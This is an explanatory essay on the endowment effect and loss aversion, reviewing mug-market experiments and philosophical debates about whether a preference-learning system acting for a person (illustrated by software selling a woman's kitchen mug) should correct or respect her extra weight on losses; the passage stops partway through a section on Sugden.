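# Loss aversion for goods people keep but not for goods they trade: a bias for preference learners to correct or a preference to respect

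## How people value goods they keep and goods they trade

People often ask far more for a thing they own than they would pay to get the same thing. Economists call this the endowment effect, a name Richard Thaler coined in 1980, and usually explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight in a decision than a gain of the same size. The effect is large for many goods that people mean to keep and enjoy, but small or absent for money they spend on ordinary purchases and for things they hold only to trade. Designers of systems that learn what people value from their choices have to decide whether to treat the extra weight on losses as an error or as part of what people want.

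Suppose a woman owns a mug that is worth $4 to her in use, meaning that having it to drink from is as good to her as having $4 more to spend. Someone offers her $6 for it. If she keeps the mug in her kitchen to drink from, she refuses, as she would refuse anything under $8. If the same mug is stock for her market stall, she accepts, as she would accept anything above $4. Now suppose that software handles her sales and has learned about her from a record of such choices. If a new offer of $6 comes in for the mug in the kitchen, should the software accept it?

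A *reference point* is the state against which a person counts a change as a gain or a loss. In the kitchen, the woman's reference point includes the mug, so a sale means losing a mug and gaining $6. Her *loss weight*, which is how much a loss counts relative to an equal gain, is 2. *Loss coding* means treating giving something up as a loss rather than as an ordinary cost or a step in an exchange. She does this with the kitchen mug but not with her stock. The kitchen is the *use frame* and the stall is the *trade frame*. *Willingness to accept* (WTA) is the lowest price at which an owner would sell, and *willingness to pay* (WTP) is the highest price at which a non-owner would buy.

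Standard economic theory predicts that the least an owner would accept for a mug (WTA) should nearly equal the most a non-owner would pay for one (WTP), because mugs are cheap and the only difference between the two people is that the owner is one mug richer.

### The mug markets

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested that prediction with real mugs and money. Their first experiment began with a market for tokens among 44 Cornell students. The experimenters told each student how much cash a token would bring him or her, an amount between $0.25 and $8.75 that varied by student. Half the students owned a token and half could buy one. Each student marked on a form whether he or she would trade at each price, and the experimenters calculated the price at which supply met demand. They then gave every second student a Cornell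 coffee mug, which the bookstore sold for $6, and ran the same market four more times. Afterwards, they picked one of these four rounds at random and carried out its trades.

The students who got mugs were chosen by where they sat, so on average they should have liked mugs no more than their neighbours did. About half of the 22 mugs should therefore have been sold, as the students who liked them most bought from those who liked them least. Trade in tokens was close to this prediction, with 12, 11 and 10 sales in three rounds against an expected 11 each time. But only 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs were sold in four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25 in every round, while the median buyer would pay $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that. Boxed pens sold slightly better, at about two fifths of the expected volume, but the median owner still asked more than twice what the median buyer would pay.

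The token rounds provide much of the evidence because students would also have traded fewer tokens if they had misunderstood the forms or asked high prices out of a bargaining habit. Some early readers of the paper still suspected that owners were asking more to push the price up. Kahneman and colleagues therefore ran another version with 59 students, picking the price at random and telling everyone so. The gap remained, with a median price of $5.75 for owners and $2.25 for buyers.

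A gap between owners' and buyers' prices may arise because owners hate to part with mugs or because buyers hate to part with money. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a third group, called choosers, who owned no mug and paid nothing. At each price on the list, a chooser said whether she would rather receive a mug or that much cash.

| Median value of a mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
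|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser University, 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| University of British Columbia, 117 students, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers face the same outcomes, since each goes home with either a mug or some cash, and they differ only in whether they start with the mug. Yet sellers value it at least twice as highly as choosers do. The results for choosers and buyers are less consistent. At Simon Fraser the two groups nearly agree, which suggests little reluctance to spend, but at British Columbia buyers value the mug well below what choosers do. Kahneman and colleagues considered the second experiment consistent with the first and concluded that the effect occurs mainly among sellers. That seems right for most of the gap, but the British Columbia figures could partly reflect a dislike of paying.

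The effect also appears when no money is involved. In an earlier experiment by Knetsch, which the same paper reports, 89 percent of students who started with a mug kept it when they could have swapped it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. Of those who started with the chocolate, only 10 percent swapped it for the mug. In a class that started with neither, 56 percent chose the mug.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people didn't cling to the tokens because a token is only a claim on cash, so its owner can subtract one sum from another. Someone who gets $6 for a $5 bill doesn't feel they have lost the bill. A mug has a use of its own, so its owner can't subtract it from a sum of money in this way. By the same reasoning, Kahneman and colleagues didn't expect dealers to be reluctant to sell goods they bought for resale, or owners to be reluctant to sell something if they can easily get a perfect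 substitute for less than the price offered. The kitchen mug example therefore assumes that the woman can't easily replace her mug for under $6. Otherwise she could sell it, buy another and keep the difference.

They also argued that loss aversion is among the "fundamental characteristics of preferences" and that the gap is not a mistake that experience or training would remove. The gap did persist through four or five rounds of practice in the markets. But people who accept every number above still disagree about whether a stable habit of choice is a fundamental characteristic of preferences.

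### Goods given up as intended

Tokens are an artificial case, but Novemsky and Kahneman (2005) made a broader claim in *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion*, that whether parting with a thing counts as a loss depends on what its owner planned to do with it. They proposed that people feel no loss aversion for exchange goods that they give up "as intended". The central case is money that a shopper brings to a shop to spend. The LitCharts study guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, retells his example of a shoe sale. To the seller, the shoes are a stand-in for the money she hopes to get, and to the customer, the money is a stand-in for the shoes, so neither suffers a loss when they swap. On their account, a collector who gives up wine he was keeping to drink does suffer a loss.

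Novemsky and Kahneman again compared sellers, buyers and choosers, over several kinds of goods and several groups of people. *When Do Losses Loom Larger Than Gains?* (Ariely, Huber and Wertenbroch, 2005), a comment in the same issue of the journal, summarizes the results. On average, people wanted about twice as much to give up a good as they would pay to acquire it, but buyers and choosers valued it the same. A chooser gives up nothing, so her price includes no loss weight. If buyers, who do hand over money, arrive at the same price, then handing over the money carries no loss weight either, and the whole twofold gap must come from parting with the good.

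Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Testing competing models of loss aversion* (2005), Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues report an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who had made conflicting predictions jointly tested whether people who pay for something see the money as a loss or only as a gain they forgo. The results broadly favoured the view that they see it as a loss, though Bateman and colleagues added in the working-paper version that the experiment had not settled the question decisively. Because Kahneman took part in both projects and their results point in different directions, the claim that planned spending involves no loss is best taken as a fair approximation, and it is much less firmly established than people's reluctance to part with goods they use.

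Novemsky and Kahneman also tested risky trades. Ariely and colleagues compare risky selling to putting the good into the pot of a poker game, where its owner may lose it and get nothing back. In risky buying, the player puts money into a pot that contains the good. The woman's loss weight of 2 shows what one might expect. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she loses her kitchen mug or wins a sum of money. Losing the mug counts as 8, so she needs a prize of $8, the same amount she would ask in an outright sale. Novemsky and Kahneman also found that adding risk made no difference to selling. Now suppose she has no mug, and the coin decides whether she loses her stake or wins a mug. She would pay $4 for the mug in a shop, but a lost stake gets her no mug, so that money is hardly spent as intended. If she counts it double, as a loss, she will stake only $2. Novemsky and Kahneman did find that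 people grew more cautious when buying became risky, though they warned that this result was less reliable than the others.

Ariely and colleagues thought well of the work but had two reservations about its method. The first was that risky buying and selling of this kind is unfamiliar. People who treat it as a poker game may be influenced by their feelings about gambling in general or about staking a prized possession, and their answers might change with practice. The second concerned the standard procedure used to elicit prices, in which each person names a price and a random draw then decides whether the trade goes ahead. In theory nobody can gain by misstating a price under these rules, but the range of possible draws can still sway people. Ariely, Mazar and Kőszegi let the price fall anywhere from $1 to $14 and added an extra cluster of draws at one end. People would pay $3.33 on average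 for a mug when the cluster was at ten cents and $8.47 when it was at $25. The random draw also adds some risk to the trades that were supposed to be certain, which makes them harder to compare with the risky ones. Ariely and colleagues suggested checking the results against plain yes-or-no offers at a single price.

These worries apply most to the risky trades. Any exact dollar figure, including the twofold gap, calls for caution because a price can more than double depending on the range of random draws. It's harder to see how the procedure alone could produce a gap between sellers and choosers, since both answer under the same rules. Kahneman and colleagues had also found a similar gap in markets that didn't use random prices.

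There is less evidence about goods people hold for trade than about goods they hold for use. Most of it comes from studies of tokens and spending money, rather than goods held as stock, such as a seller's box of mugs. Ariely and colleagues point out that experimenters typically give people something and then ask them to part with it, and seldom study owners who already intend to sell. One exception they cite is a study by Simonson and Drolet, which found that once people have decided to sell something, the market price becomes the main influence on the lowest price they will accept, as with the woman at her stall. Ariely and colleagues also note that people resist spending money outside the budget they had in mind for it, so they can treat even cash like a good held for use.

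Legal ownership also doesn't determine whether a person treats a sale as a loss. In *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, Reb and Connolly (2007) independently varied whether students held a mug and whether they were told they owned it. Holding the mug raised the average value students placed on it from $3.00 to $3.84, while legal ownership made no significant difference. The woman owns the mug in both frames, so nobody could have predicted from her ownership which price she would ask.

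### Where the example's prices come from

All the woman's prices follow from three assumptions: the mug's use value is 4, her loss weight is 2, and money she spends as planned carries no loss weight.

Start with buying. If she had no mug, getting one would be a gain of 4, and each dollar she paid would count as one. Her WTP is $4. In the use frame, selling the mug is a loss of 4, which she doubles to 8, while each dollar she receives counts as one. Her WTA is $8, and an offer of $6 leaves her, by her own reckoning, 2 short. In the trade frame she doesn't double anything. If no customer turns up she can take the mug home and drink from it, which is worth 4, so any price above $4 beats keeping it and an offer of $6 leaves her 2 ahead. (This assumes she expects no better offer. If mugs like hers regularly fetched $7, she would wait.)

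Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, a review of the research, set out a more general version. They divide what a person gets from an outcome into ordinary consumption utility and *gain-loss utility*, the part that comes from comparing the outcome with the reference point. Gain-loss utility has an overall importance η (eta), and within it losses count λ (lambda) times as much as gains. In their model an owner trades a mug away only if what she gets in return is worth at least

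(1 + ηλ) / (1 + η) × the use value of the mug.

If losses and gains count equally, λ and the fraction are both 1, and she sells at $4. If η is 1 and λ is 3, the fraction is 4/2, or 2, and she sells at $8. Her loss weight of 2 is the whole fraction, not λ, which covers only the gain-loss part.

The dispute over spending matters little here, because the conflict over the $6 offer is entirely between her two selling prices. If Bateman and colleagues are right that buyers treat the money they spend as a loss, and if she gives that loss double weight, as she does the loss of the mug, her WTP falls from $4 to $2. Her selling prices stay the same, because a seller receives money rather than spending it.

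### Why one number for the mug will not do

A *value learner* is a system that infers what a person wants from choices, ratings or other behaviour, in order to act for that person. The software that handles the woman's sales is one. The simplest design would assign each thing she might have a single number, its utility, and look for the numbers that best explain her choices. This fails for the mug, because refusing $6 in the kitchen implies that it is worth more than $6 to her, while accepting $6 at the stall implies that it is worth less. A learner that treated the conflict as random error would estimate a value perhaps near $6 and predict that she might accept or refuse the offer in either place, when in fact she always refuses in the kitchen and always accepts at the stall.

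If the learner takes the frame into account, it can fit her choices in at least two ways. It can model the mug as always worth $4 to her, with something doubling that figure when she parts with a mug she uses. Or it can model keeping a mug she uses as worth $8 to her and keeping one she means to sell as worth $4. The two models predict the same choice at every price, so the difference matters only when the learner has to act for her. If it sells the kitchen mug for $6, she gains $2 if the mug is worth $4 to her and loses $2 if it is worth $8. People face the same problem when they set policy. Ericson and Fuster note that when WTA and WTP diverge for something like a public good, it is unclear which one policy-makers should use.

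Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have given four main answers. The first is to correct the loss weight as an error. The learner estimates it from her choices and removes it, so the mug counts as $4 in either frame and the learner sells. The second is to respect the loss weight as part of what she wants, so the learner keeps the mug in the kitchen and sells the one at the stall. The third is to follow her choices where the frames agree, keeping the mug if the offer is below $4 and selling it if the offer is above $8, and to leave the matter open for offers in between, including $6. The fourth is to count the extra $4 only to the extent that she actually misses the mug once it is gone.

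## The case for treating the extra weight on losses as an error

If the software treats the woman's loss weight as an error, it sells her kitchen mug for $6. The simplest argument for doing so is that she faces the same two outcomes in the kitchen and at the stall, a mug to drink from or $6, and only whether she thinks of the sale as a loss differs. If $6 is better for her than the mug at the stall, it's hard to see how thinking of the exchange differently could make it worse for her in the kitchen.

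Even opponents of correction accept part of this. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss the gap between sellers' and choosers' valuations of a mug at Simon Fraser. They think it would be very difficult to argue that being given a mug, rather than offered one, is a good reason to value it twice as highly. But they add that this leaves open whether the sellers' $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 is too low. Similarly, the woman could make her selling prices agree by asking $8 at the stall.

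Defenders of correction therefore need a reason to prefer the lower figure, and they can find one in her other prices. She values a mug at $4 when she is buying one, when she is choosing between a mug and money, and when she is selling one at her stall. Only her price for a mug from her kitchen is higher. That is a fair reason to suspect the kitchen price, but it doesn't prove the price wrong, because that is also the only price she sets on a mug she uses. If giving up a mug she uses really is worse for her than never getting one, only the kitchen price could reflect that.

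Philosophers and economists often defend consistency by describing a money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leaves her with the same goods but less money. The woman's prices don't allow one. Someone could buy a mug from her stall for $4.50 but couldn't sell it back to her for more than $4, so she would gain at least 50 cents. Infante and colleagues make the same point with a person who never exchanges anything. No fixed ranking of goods explains that person's behaviour, yet nobody can pump money out of her. If the woman's loss weight is a mistake, the harm is that she turns down good offers, including this one, which would gain her $2.

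A human adviser might point out the inconsistency and let her decide. But *If nudge cannot be applied* (Li, Li and Wakker, 2014) uses four thought experiments to show that a decision analyst can't always avoid deciding whether to go against a client's stated preference. The software has to make that decision if the buyer wants an answer before the software can ask her.

### Evidence that the habit is a mistake

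People tend to drop mistaken habits with practice, so if the extra weight on losses is an error, people who trade a lot should show less of it. John List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, tested this at a sportscard show, where professional dealers and ordinary collectors trade memorabilia. He gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and then offered to swap it for the other. Because the assignment was random, about half of the participants should have wanted to swap. Of 74 dealers, 33 swapped (45 percent), compared with 17 of 74 ordinary visitors (23 percent). Among the visitors, 14 of the 30 who traded most often swapped, but only 3 of the other 44 did.

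List found that market experience itself played a significant part in removing the reluctance to trade, after testing whether these figures could instead mean that people who hate parting with things don't take up trading. In *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (2004), he ran a similar experiment with more than 375 people, this time using mugs and candy bars. Inexperienced consumers again tended to keep whatever he had given them, while very experienced traders chose largely as if it made no difference which item they started with. List concluded that people carry what they learn from trading over to goods they don't normally trade.

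Kahneman and colleagues had argued that experience would not remove the gap, but their students had only a few rounds of practice, whereas List's traders had experience of real trading. If people give up a habit after seeing enough of its results, that is some reason to think the habit was bad for them.

But experienced traders may hold goods for a different purpose. Kahneman and colleagues expected dealers to part readily with things they had bought for resale. The results with mugs and candy bars show that the dealers' attitude extends beyond the goods they deal in, but someone who trades all day may well see a free mug as one more thing to trade. In that case List's dealers were in the trade frame, where the woman puts no extra weight on losses either. A better test would use mugs that dealers had taken home and drunk from every morning. People can also lose a reaction without learning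 that it was wrong. Surgeons get used to the sight of blood, but that doesn't show that other people are mistaken to dislike it.

A different kind of evidence comes from choices in which nobody can lose anything. In *Simplicity Equivalents*, Oprea (2022) asked people to value sums of money that they were certain to receive but that were split into parts to resemble lotteries. Their valuations showed the same patterns as valuations of real lotteries, including apparent loss aversion, often just as strongly. People who showed the patterns in one task also tended to show them in the other. Oprea suggests that much of this behaviour comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth. If he is right, part of any loss weight that a learner estimates from gambles is a calculation error, and there is a good case for removing that part. The result is less relevant to the kitchen mug,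 because the woman doesn't have to add up a complicated set of payments to compare her mug with $6.

### How to remove a loss weight

Debiasing means estimating the loss weight from a person's choices and then removing it before judging what is best for her. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) developed a method for risky choices that combines two theories. Under expected utility theory, which they take as the standard for good decisions, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe what people do, adds a loss weight and allows for people giving some probabilities too much or too little weight.

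*Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden 2022) describes an attempt to solve a problem with health surveys. Suppose that, for a patient, death has a utility of 0, full health has a utility of 1, and a chronic illness has a utility of 0.5. An interviewer asks her what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be just as good as living with the illness. If she gives losses no extra weight, she answers 50 percent.

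Now suppose that she takes life with the illness as her reference point and has a loss weight of 2. Full health would be a gain of 0.5, and death would be a loss of 0.5, which she doubles to 1. If *p* is the chance of full health, she is indifferent when

0.5 × *p* = 1 × (1 − *p*),

so she answers two thirds. An interviewer who took this at face value would record the utility of her illness as 0.67 rather than 0.5.

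The interviewer can also ask the question in reverse, by fixing the chance of full health at two thirds and asking which state of health would be just as good as the gamble. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that people who answer this version think of the outcomes as gains. The patient then names a state with a utility of 0.67, which is better than the illness she started with. Sugden reports that surveys usually find a discrepancy in this direction. (The example leaves out probability weights, which also affect the answers.)

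The correction has three steps:

1. Fit a version of prospect theory to the person's choices. This gives a utility for each outcome, a loss weight, and two numbers that describe how she distorts probabilities, one for gains and one for losses.
2. Set the loss weight and both probability numbers to 1, so that they have no effect.
3. Keep the utilities and pick the option with the highest expected utility, using the true probabilities.

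The correction turns the patient's answer of two thirds back into a utility of 0.5. When Bleichrodt and colleagues tested it in an experiment, it removed the discrepancies between the two kinds of question. Sugden takes this as evidence that loss aversion causes the discrepancies, but not as evidence of which utility is the true one. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended the correction only when an interviewer can't ask people to reconsider their answers.

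The kitchen mug case is simpler because it involves no probabilities. The software sets the woman's loss weight to 1, which lowers her minimum selling price to $4, so it accepts the $6 offer.

However, Bleichrodt and colleagues meant to correct loss aversion only when it comes from an irrelevant change in how someone describes the choice. If there are "intrinsic reasons" why a loss is worse than an equal gain is good, they count the difference as part of the person's genuine utility. So anyone applying their method to the mug must first decide which kind of loss aversion the woman has, and the three steps don't help with that.

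The correction also depends on the choice of model. Bleichrodt and colleagues gave each outcome a utility that doesn't depend on the reference point, whereas in Tversky and Kahneman's standard version people value only gains and losses. Sugden notes that Bleichrodt's group made this change partly for convenience, since it let them separate loss aversion from utility and link their model to expected utility theory. If the software used the other model that fits the woman's choices, in which keeping the kitchen mug is simply worth $8 to her, there would be no loss weight for the software to remove.

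### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Correction is easiest to accept when it leaves people's goals alone and only improves how they pursue them. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, calls this means paternalism and asks whether debiasing qualifies. She sees why it might. Inconsistent choices alone don't show which choice better fits a person's goals, but the fitted utilities seem to, because they look like a record of how much the person values each outcome. Thoma accepts, for the sake of argument, that expected utility theory is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but she still has two main objections.

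The fitted utilities may leave out some of what a person cares about. The same model can fit two people who make exactly the same choices, even though one cares only about money and the other also cares about the chance of avoiding any loss. Debiasing might help the first person, but it would ignore one of the second person's goals. The loss weight may reflect that a person cares more about losses than about gains, or thinking of something as a loss may lead her to give it more weight than her own values warrant. Anyone who drops the loss weight assumes the second explanation, but Thoma argues that it is hard to tell from choices alone which is true.

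Thoma mentions some evidence in favour of debiasing. In a few studies, the utilities from prospect theory matched people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another when no risk was involved. But one of the studies she cites used only gambles in which every outcome was a gain, so it can't help decide whether the extra weight on losses belongs among a person's goals.

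Thoma's other objection is about risk. She imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally, however many he has already had. He prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 cookies or none, which gives 50 on average, and would take the gamble only if the certain number fell below 45. His cousin values cookies the same way but prefers the gamble. Thoma thinks both are reasonable, and both can satisfy expected utility theory. But if a person's caution shows up in a fitted model as a loss weight or a probability weight, debiasing removes it and makes her choose as the cousin would, even though expected utility theory doesn't require her to be neutral about risk.

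This second objection doesn't apply to the sale of the mug, because exchanging it for $6 involves no risk. The first objection still applies, because by selling the mug, the software treats the woman's reluctance to part with something she uses as if it weren't one of the things she cares about.

For risky choices, Thoma prefers the gentler correction of using the expected utility model that comes closest to the person's actual choices. The equivalent for the mug would be to use the single value that best fits the woman's record, but this works badly because that value would depend on where people happened to make her offers. Suppose she has had offers spread evenly between $4 and $8 in both places. With any value above $4, the software wrongly predicts that she will refuse some offers at the stall, and with any value below $8, it wrongly predicts that she will accept some in the kitchen.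 The value that produces the fewest wrong predictions is therefore $8 if she got most of her offers in the kitchen and $4 if she got most of them at the stall.

### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues have a more basic objection to preference purification, their term for any attempt to work out what a person would have preferred if she had made no errors of reasoning. In their view, it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices, and the economist tries to see through the shell to what the agent wants. But they know of no psychological theory that explains how this agent would arrive at consistent preferences.

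To show the difficulty, they imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no error by following his inclination to take the more prominent one, so even a perfect reasoner's choices could depend on the display.

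The woman's case is similar. If she had the same powers, she would know what $6 could buy and how often she would use the mug, and she would avoid ordinary factual mistakes, such as overestimating how much she would miss it. But she might still be reluctant to let it go, and it's not clear what principle of reasoning that would violate. Infante and colleagues contrast such cases with that of households that buy the same electricity on an unnecessarily expensive tariff. An outsider can identify the households' mistake by comparing prices, but has no similar list for ranking a used mug against $6.

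They also question whether the options are the same in both frames, quoting the economist Michael Bacharach, who wrote that in decision theory "there are no unproblematically given 'same things'". If we count only mugs and dollars, the woman faces the same choice twice and decides it differently, but if we distinguish giving up a mug she uses from selling stock, she faces two different choices. This weakens the argument from sameness but doesn't defeat it entirely, because if every difference in description created a new option, nobody could ever be inconsistent.

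People sometimes decide that a choice they made was a mistake. Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern expected utility theory, found that his own answers to a pair of choices between gambles broke its rules. He rewrote the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, changed one of his answers and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they see no reason to think that his line of reflection led to the only correct answer. The woman might conclude that $4 is the right price if she imagined having no mug, but she might equally conclude that it is $8 if she imagined a customer walking off with the mug she drinks from every day.

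Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised the work of the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Their answer to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), sets out his main example, in which Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that Joe really prefers fruit.

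Infante and colleagues respond that Joe may weigh things differently in different situations. In front of a mirror he regrets eating the cake, but if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. They argue that treating the Joe at the mirror as the real Joe brings back the idea of an inner agent. They also report that Hausman himself dismissed Bleichrodt and colleagues' method as "question-begging".

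Hausman seems right that a person's other attitudes can sometimes show that a choice was a mistake. If the woman had often complained about her crowded kitchen and wished she had taken earlier offers, the software would have a good reason to sell, whether or not people have inner agents. But that reason would come from her complaints and regrets, and the loss weight in a fitted model can't replace that evidence.

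Defenders of purification can also avoid making any claim about how people reason. They can define a person's purified preferences as the ones she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences all fit together and she were otherwise changed as little as possible. This definition doesn't require a coherent person to exist inside the real one, just as an editor can remove contradictions from a manuscript without believing that the author has already written a perfect draft.

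This answers the objection about the inner agent but doesn't settle the price of the mug. If only the woman's two selling prices are at issue, lowering the $8 price to $4 is as small a change as raising the $4 price to $8. If she sees giving up a mug she uses as different from selling stock, she may already be coherent, and then neither price needs to change. General knowledge about what is good for people can break some ties. For example, it gives a reason to choose fruit over cake, because health usually matters to a good life. But there is no such knowledge about whether people are better off with a favourite mug or with $6.

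### Corrections that planners make in their own name

Sugden thinks much of the debiasing method can be kept without any claim about errors or true preferences. He calls the result regularisation. A planner fits a model to people's choices, decides what standards of consistency his own judgements should meet, and adjusts the model until it meets them. Setting the loss weight to 1 is then the planner's normative judgement, and he doesn't have to say that people were wrong to weight losses differently. Sugden finds some support for this reading in Bleichrodt and colleagues' own paper, where they warn that biases "are not to be interpreted as irrationalities on the client's part".

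Sugden's main example is a public health service, which has to divide limited resources among patients and owes the public a consistent account of how it does so. Private citizens have no such duty and may make each choice separately. Sugden would extend the approach to some professionals who act for a client, such as a financial adviser who uses a risk questionnaire to build a consistent investment plan. He would also allow officials to use it when they try to influence people's private choices, provided that they don't claim to be revealing what those people truly want.

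On this view, the software's designers could tell the woman that they themselves have chosen to value every mug at its use value. This would be more honest than telling her that she really wants to sell, and it would let her object before she lost the mug. But the health service needs a common scale because it has to compare patients. The software acts for one woman and can keep one price for her kitchen and another for her stall without being unfair to anybody, so its designers would need some other reason to insist on $4.

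## The case for treating it as part of what people want

If the loss weight is part of what the woman wants, the software should turn down $6 for the mug in her kitchen and keep selling mugs from her stall for anything above $4. Some people defend this policy because they think she isn't choosing between the same things at home and at the stall. Others think it is reasonable to be attached to what one already has, or that the choice is hers whether it is reasonable or not.

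### Whether she faces the same choice twice

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest picks one of two pieces of fruit and his host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, he takes the small one out of politeness. His choices form a cycle if we look only at the fruit he takes, but he isn't confused, because he also cares whether he leaves his host with a small apple or an orange, and that makes them different outcomes.

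The woman can defend her two prices in the same way, by saying that selling stock and selling a mug she meant to drink from tomorrow are different outcomes.

Again, this defence could justify anyone's preferences. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome, so he counts these as two different outcomes. His explanation seems reasonable, but splitting outcomes this way could excuse any circle of preferences.

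Broome suggested two remedies. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people split outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless some difference justifies a preference. Either way, somebody has to judge which differences are worth caring about. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, argued that this is a problem for followers of David Hume, who think that reason can condemn inconsistent preferences but never a single preference by itself. He thought that without such judgements they can't condemn inconsistency in practical choices either.

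So neither the woman's two prices for one mug nor her claim to see two different outcomes is enough to settle whether her preference should be corrected. Suppose she refused an email inviting her to "give up your mug for $6" and accepted one inviting her to "receive $6 for your mug". Once the mug has gone, it's hard to see why the wording should matter to her. Losing a mug she had planned to use is a better reason for her to treat the outcomes differently, since it changes her morning, but a mug from the stall would hold coffee just as well. The kitchen mug differs from that one because she has made it part of her life and her plans, and the question is whether that is worth $4.

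The software's designers face the same problem when they decide what to record. Recording whether she was using the mug may help, but if they also record the weekday, the weather and the buyer's name, no two of her choices can conflict, and the software learns nothing it can apply to the next offer.

One way to limit the splitting is to ask people what they care about. The philosopher James Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how the two options compare. If Maurice had never noticed the circle, or didn't care about it, Dreier would call his preferences irrational. Mamou criticises the formal version of this test, which has people rank pairs of options they could never face. The plain question is still worth asking the woman. If she said she had never thought about the difference between the kitchen and the stall, her $8 price would look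 much more like a mistake.

### Attachment to what one already has

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, offers a reason to care about the difference. He describes and begins to defend a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable even when something of greater value could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, rather than simply for how much value it contains.

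In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, then gives Job ten children and twice as many animals as he had before. The new animals may well make up for the old ones, but no number of new children would make up for those who died. Nebel contrasts this with a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without expense or disruption, providing new signs and new memories for every driver. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left merely because the British drive there now.

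The kitchen mug falls somewhere between Job's children and the side of the road. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test for such cases. Someone who opposes changes in both directions should explain why things are best exactly as they are, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect an irrational bias. The woman fits this pattern because she won't give up the mug for $6 but wouldn't pay $6 to get it if she didn't have it. Bostrom and Ord wouldn't accept loss aversion as an explanation. Nebel replies that if Cohen is right, losing a valuable thing that exists really is worse than failing to gain one of equal value, so the woman has a reason for her choices.

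Like Infante and colleagues, Nebel doubts that better information would always remove a preference for keeping what one already owns. The preference would disappear if people chose without knowing which things were theirs. But critics who use that test to dismiss the preference are assuming that this knowledge shouldn't matter, which is what they need to show.

Cohen's view nevertheless suits great paintings and old universities better than mugs. A sale doesn't destroy the mug, so a reason to preserve valuable things isn't a reason to refuse the $6. The mugs on the stall also exist already, so the woman's mug differs from them only in its relation to her. Cohen's view can therefore support her refusal only through what he calls personal valuing.

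Personal attachment usually takes time to grow, so it is a poor defence of loss weights in general. The students in Kahneman and colleagues' markets had only just received their mugs when they asked about twice what the choosers thought a mug was worth. Cohen's argument could justify a high asking price from a woman who has drunk from the same mug for years, but it's hard to see how it could justify the students' price, and a loss weight of 2 fits both. The argument also doesn't determine how large the weight should be. The reason to preserve a mug might be worth 50 cents, and Nebel says that the reason to preserve things isn't absolute and that people may disagree about how strong it is.

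Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, objects that people who believe in maximising value can also explain many of Cohen's cases, by counting a thing's history as one source of its value. On that approach, years of use might have made the kitchen mug worth $8 to its owner, so she could sensibly refuse $6 for it without giving losses extra weight. The two explanations predict different behaviour if a thief takes the mug and she gets used to being without it. If she had refused the $6 only because she gives losses extra weight, she would now pay up to $4 to get the mug back. If that mug was special to her, she would pay up to $8 for it, but only $4 for another just like it.

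If we defer to people's attachment to their present lives, we might seem to endorse the situation of the hopeless beggars and dominated housewives Sen wrote about, who adjust their wishes to what they can get. Nebel answers that we can reject such preferences on other grounds, because domination gives a person reasons to want to escape it whether or not she has come to prefer it. We have no comparable grounds for rejecting a preference for keeping a mug.

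### Who may overrule her

People may be entitled to act on an attachment even if it is foolish. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that economists should advise individuals on how to pursue their common interests, not advise a ruler on what is good for them. Collins (2018), in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, quotes Sugden's reply to people who ask what he would do about other people's unhealthy diets: "I am not a benevolent autocrat, nor the adviser to one."

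Sugden extends the argument about Joe and the cake to Jane, who resolves at New Year to drink less but later orders an extra glass of wine in a restaurant. Other economists see a lapse of self-control, but he thinks she may simply have weighed her reasons differently at dinner, as the woman with the mugs may do at home and at work.

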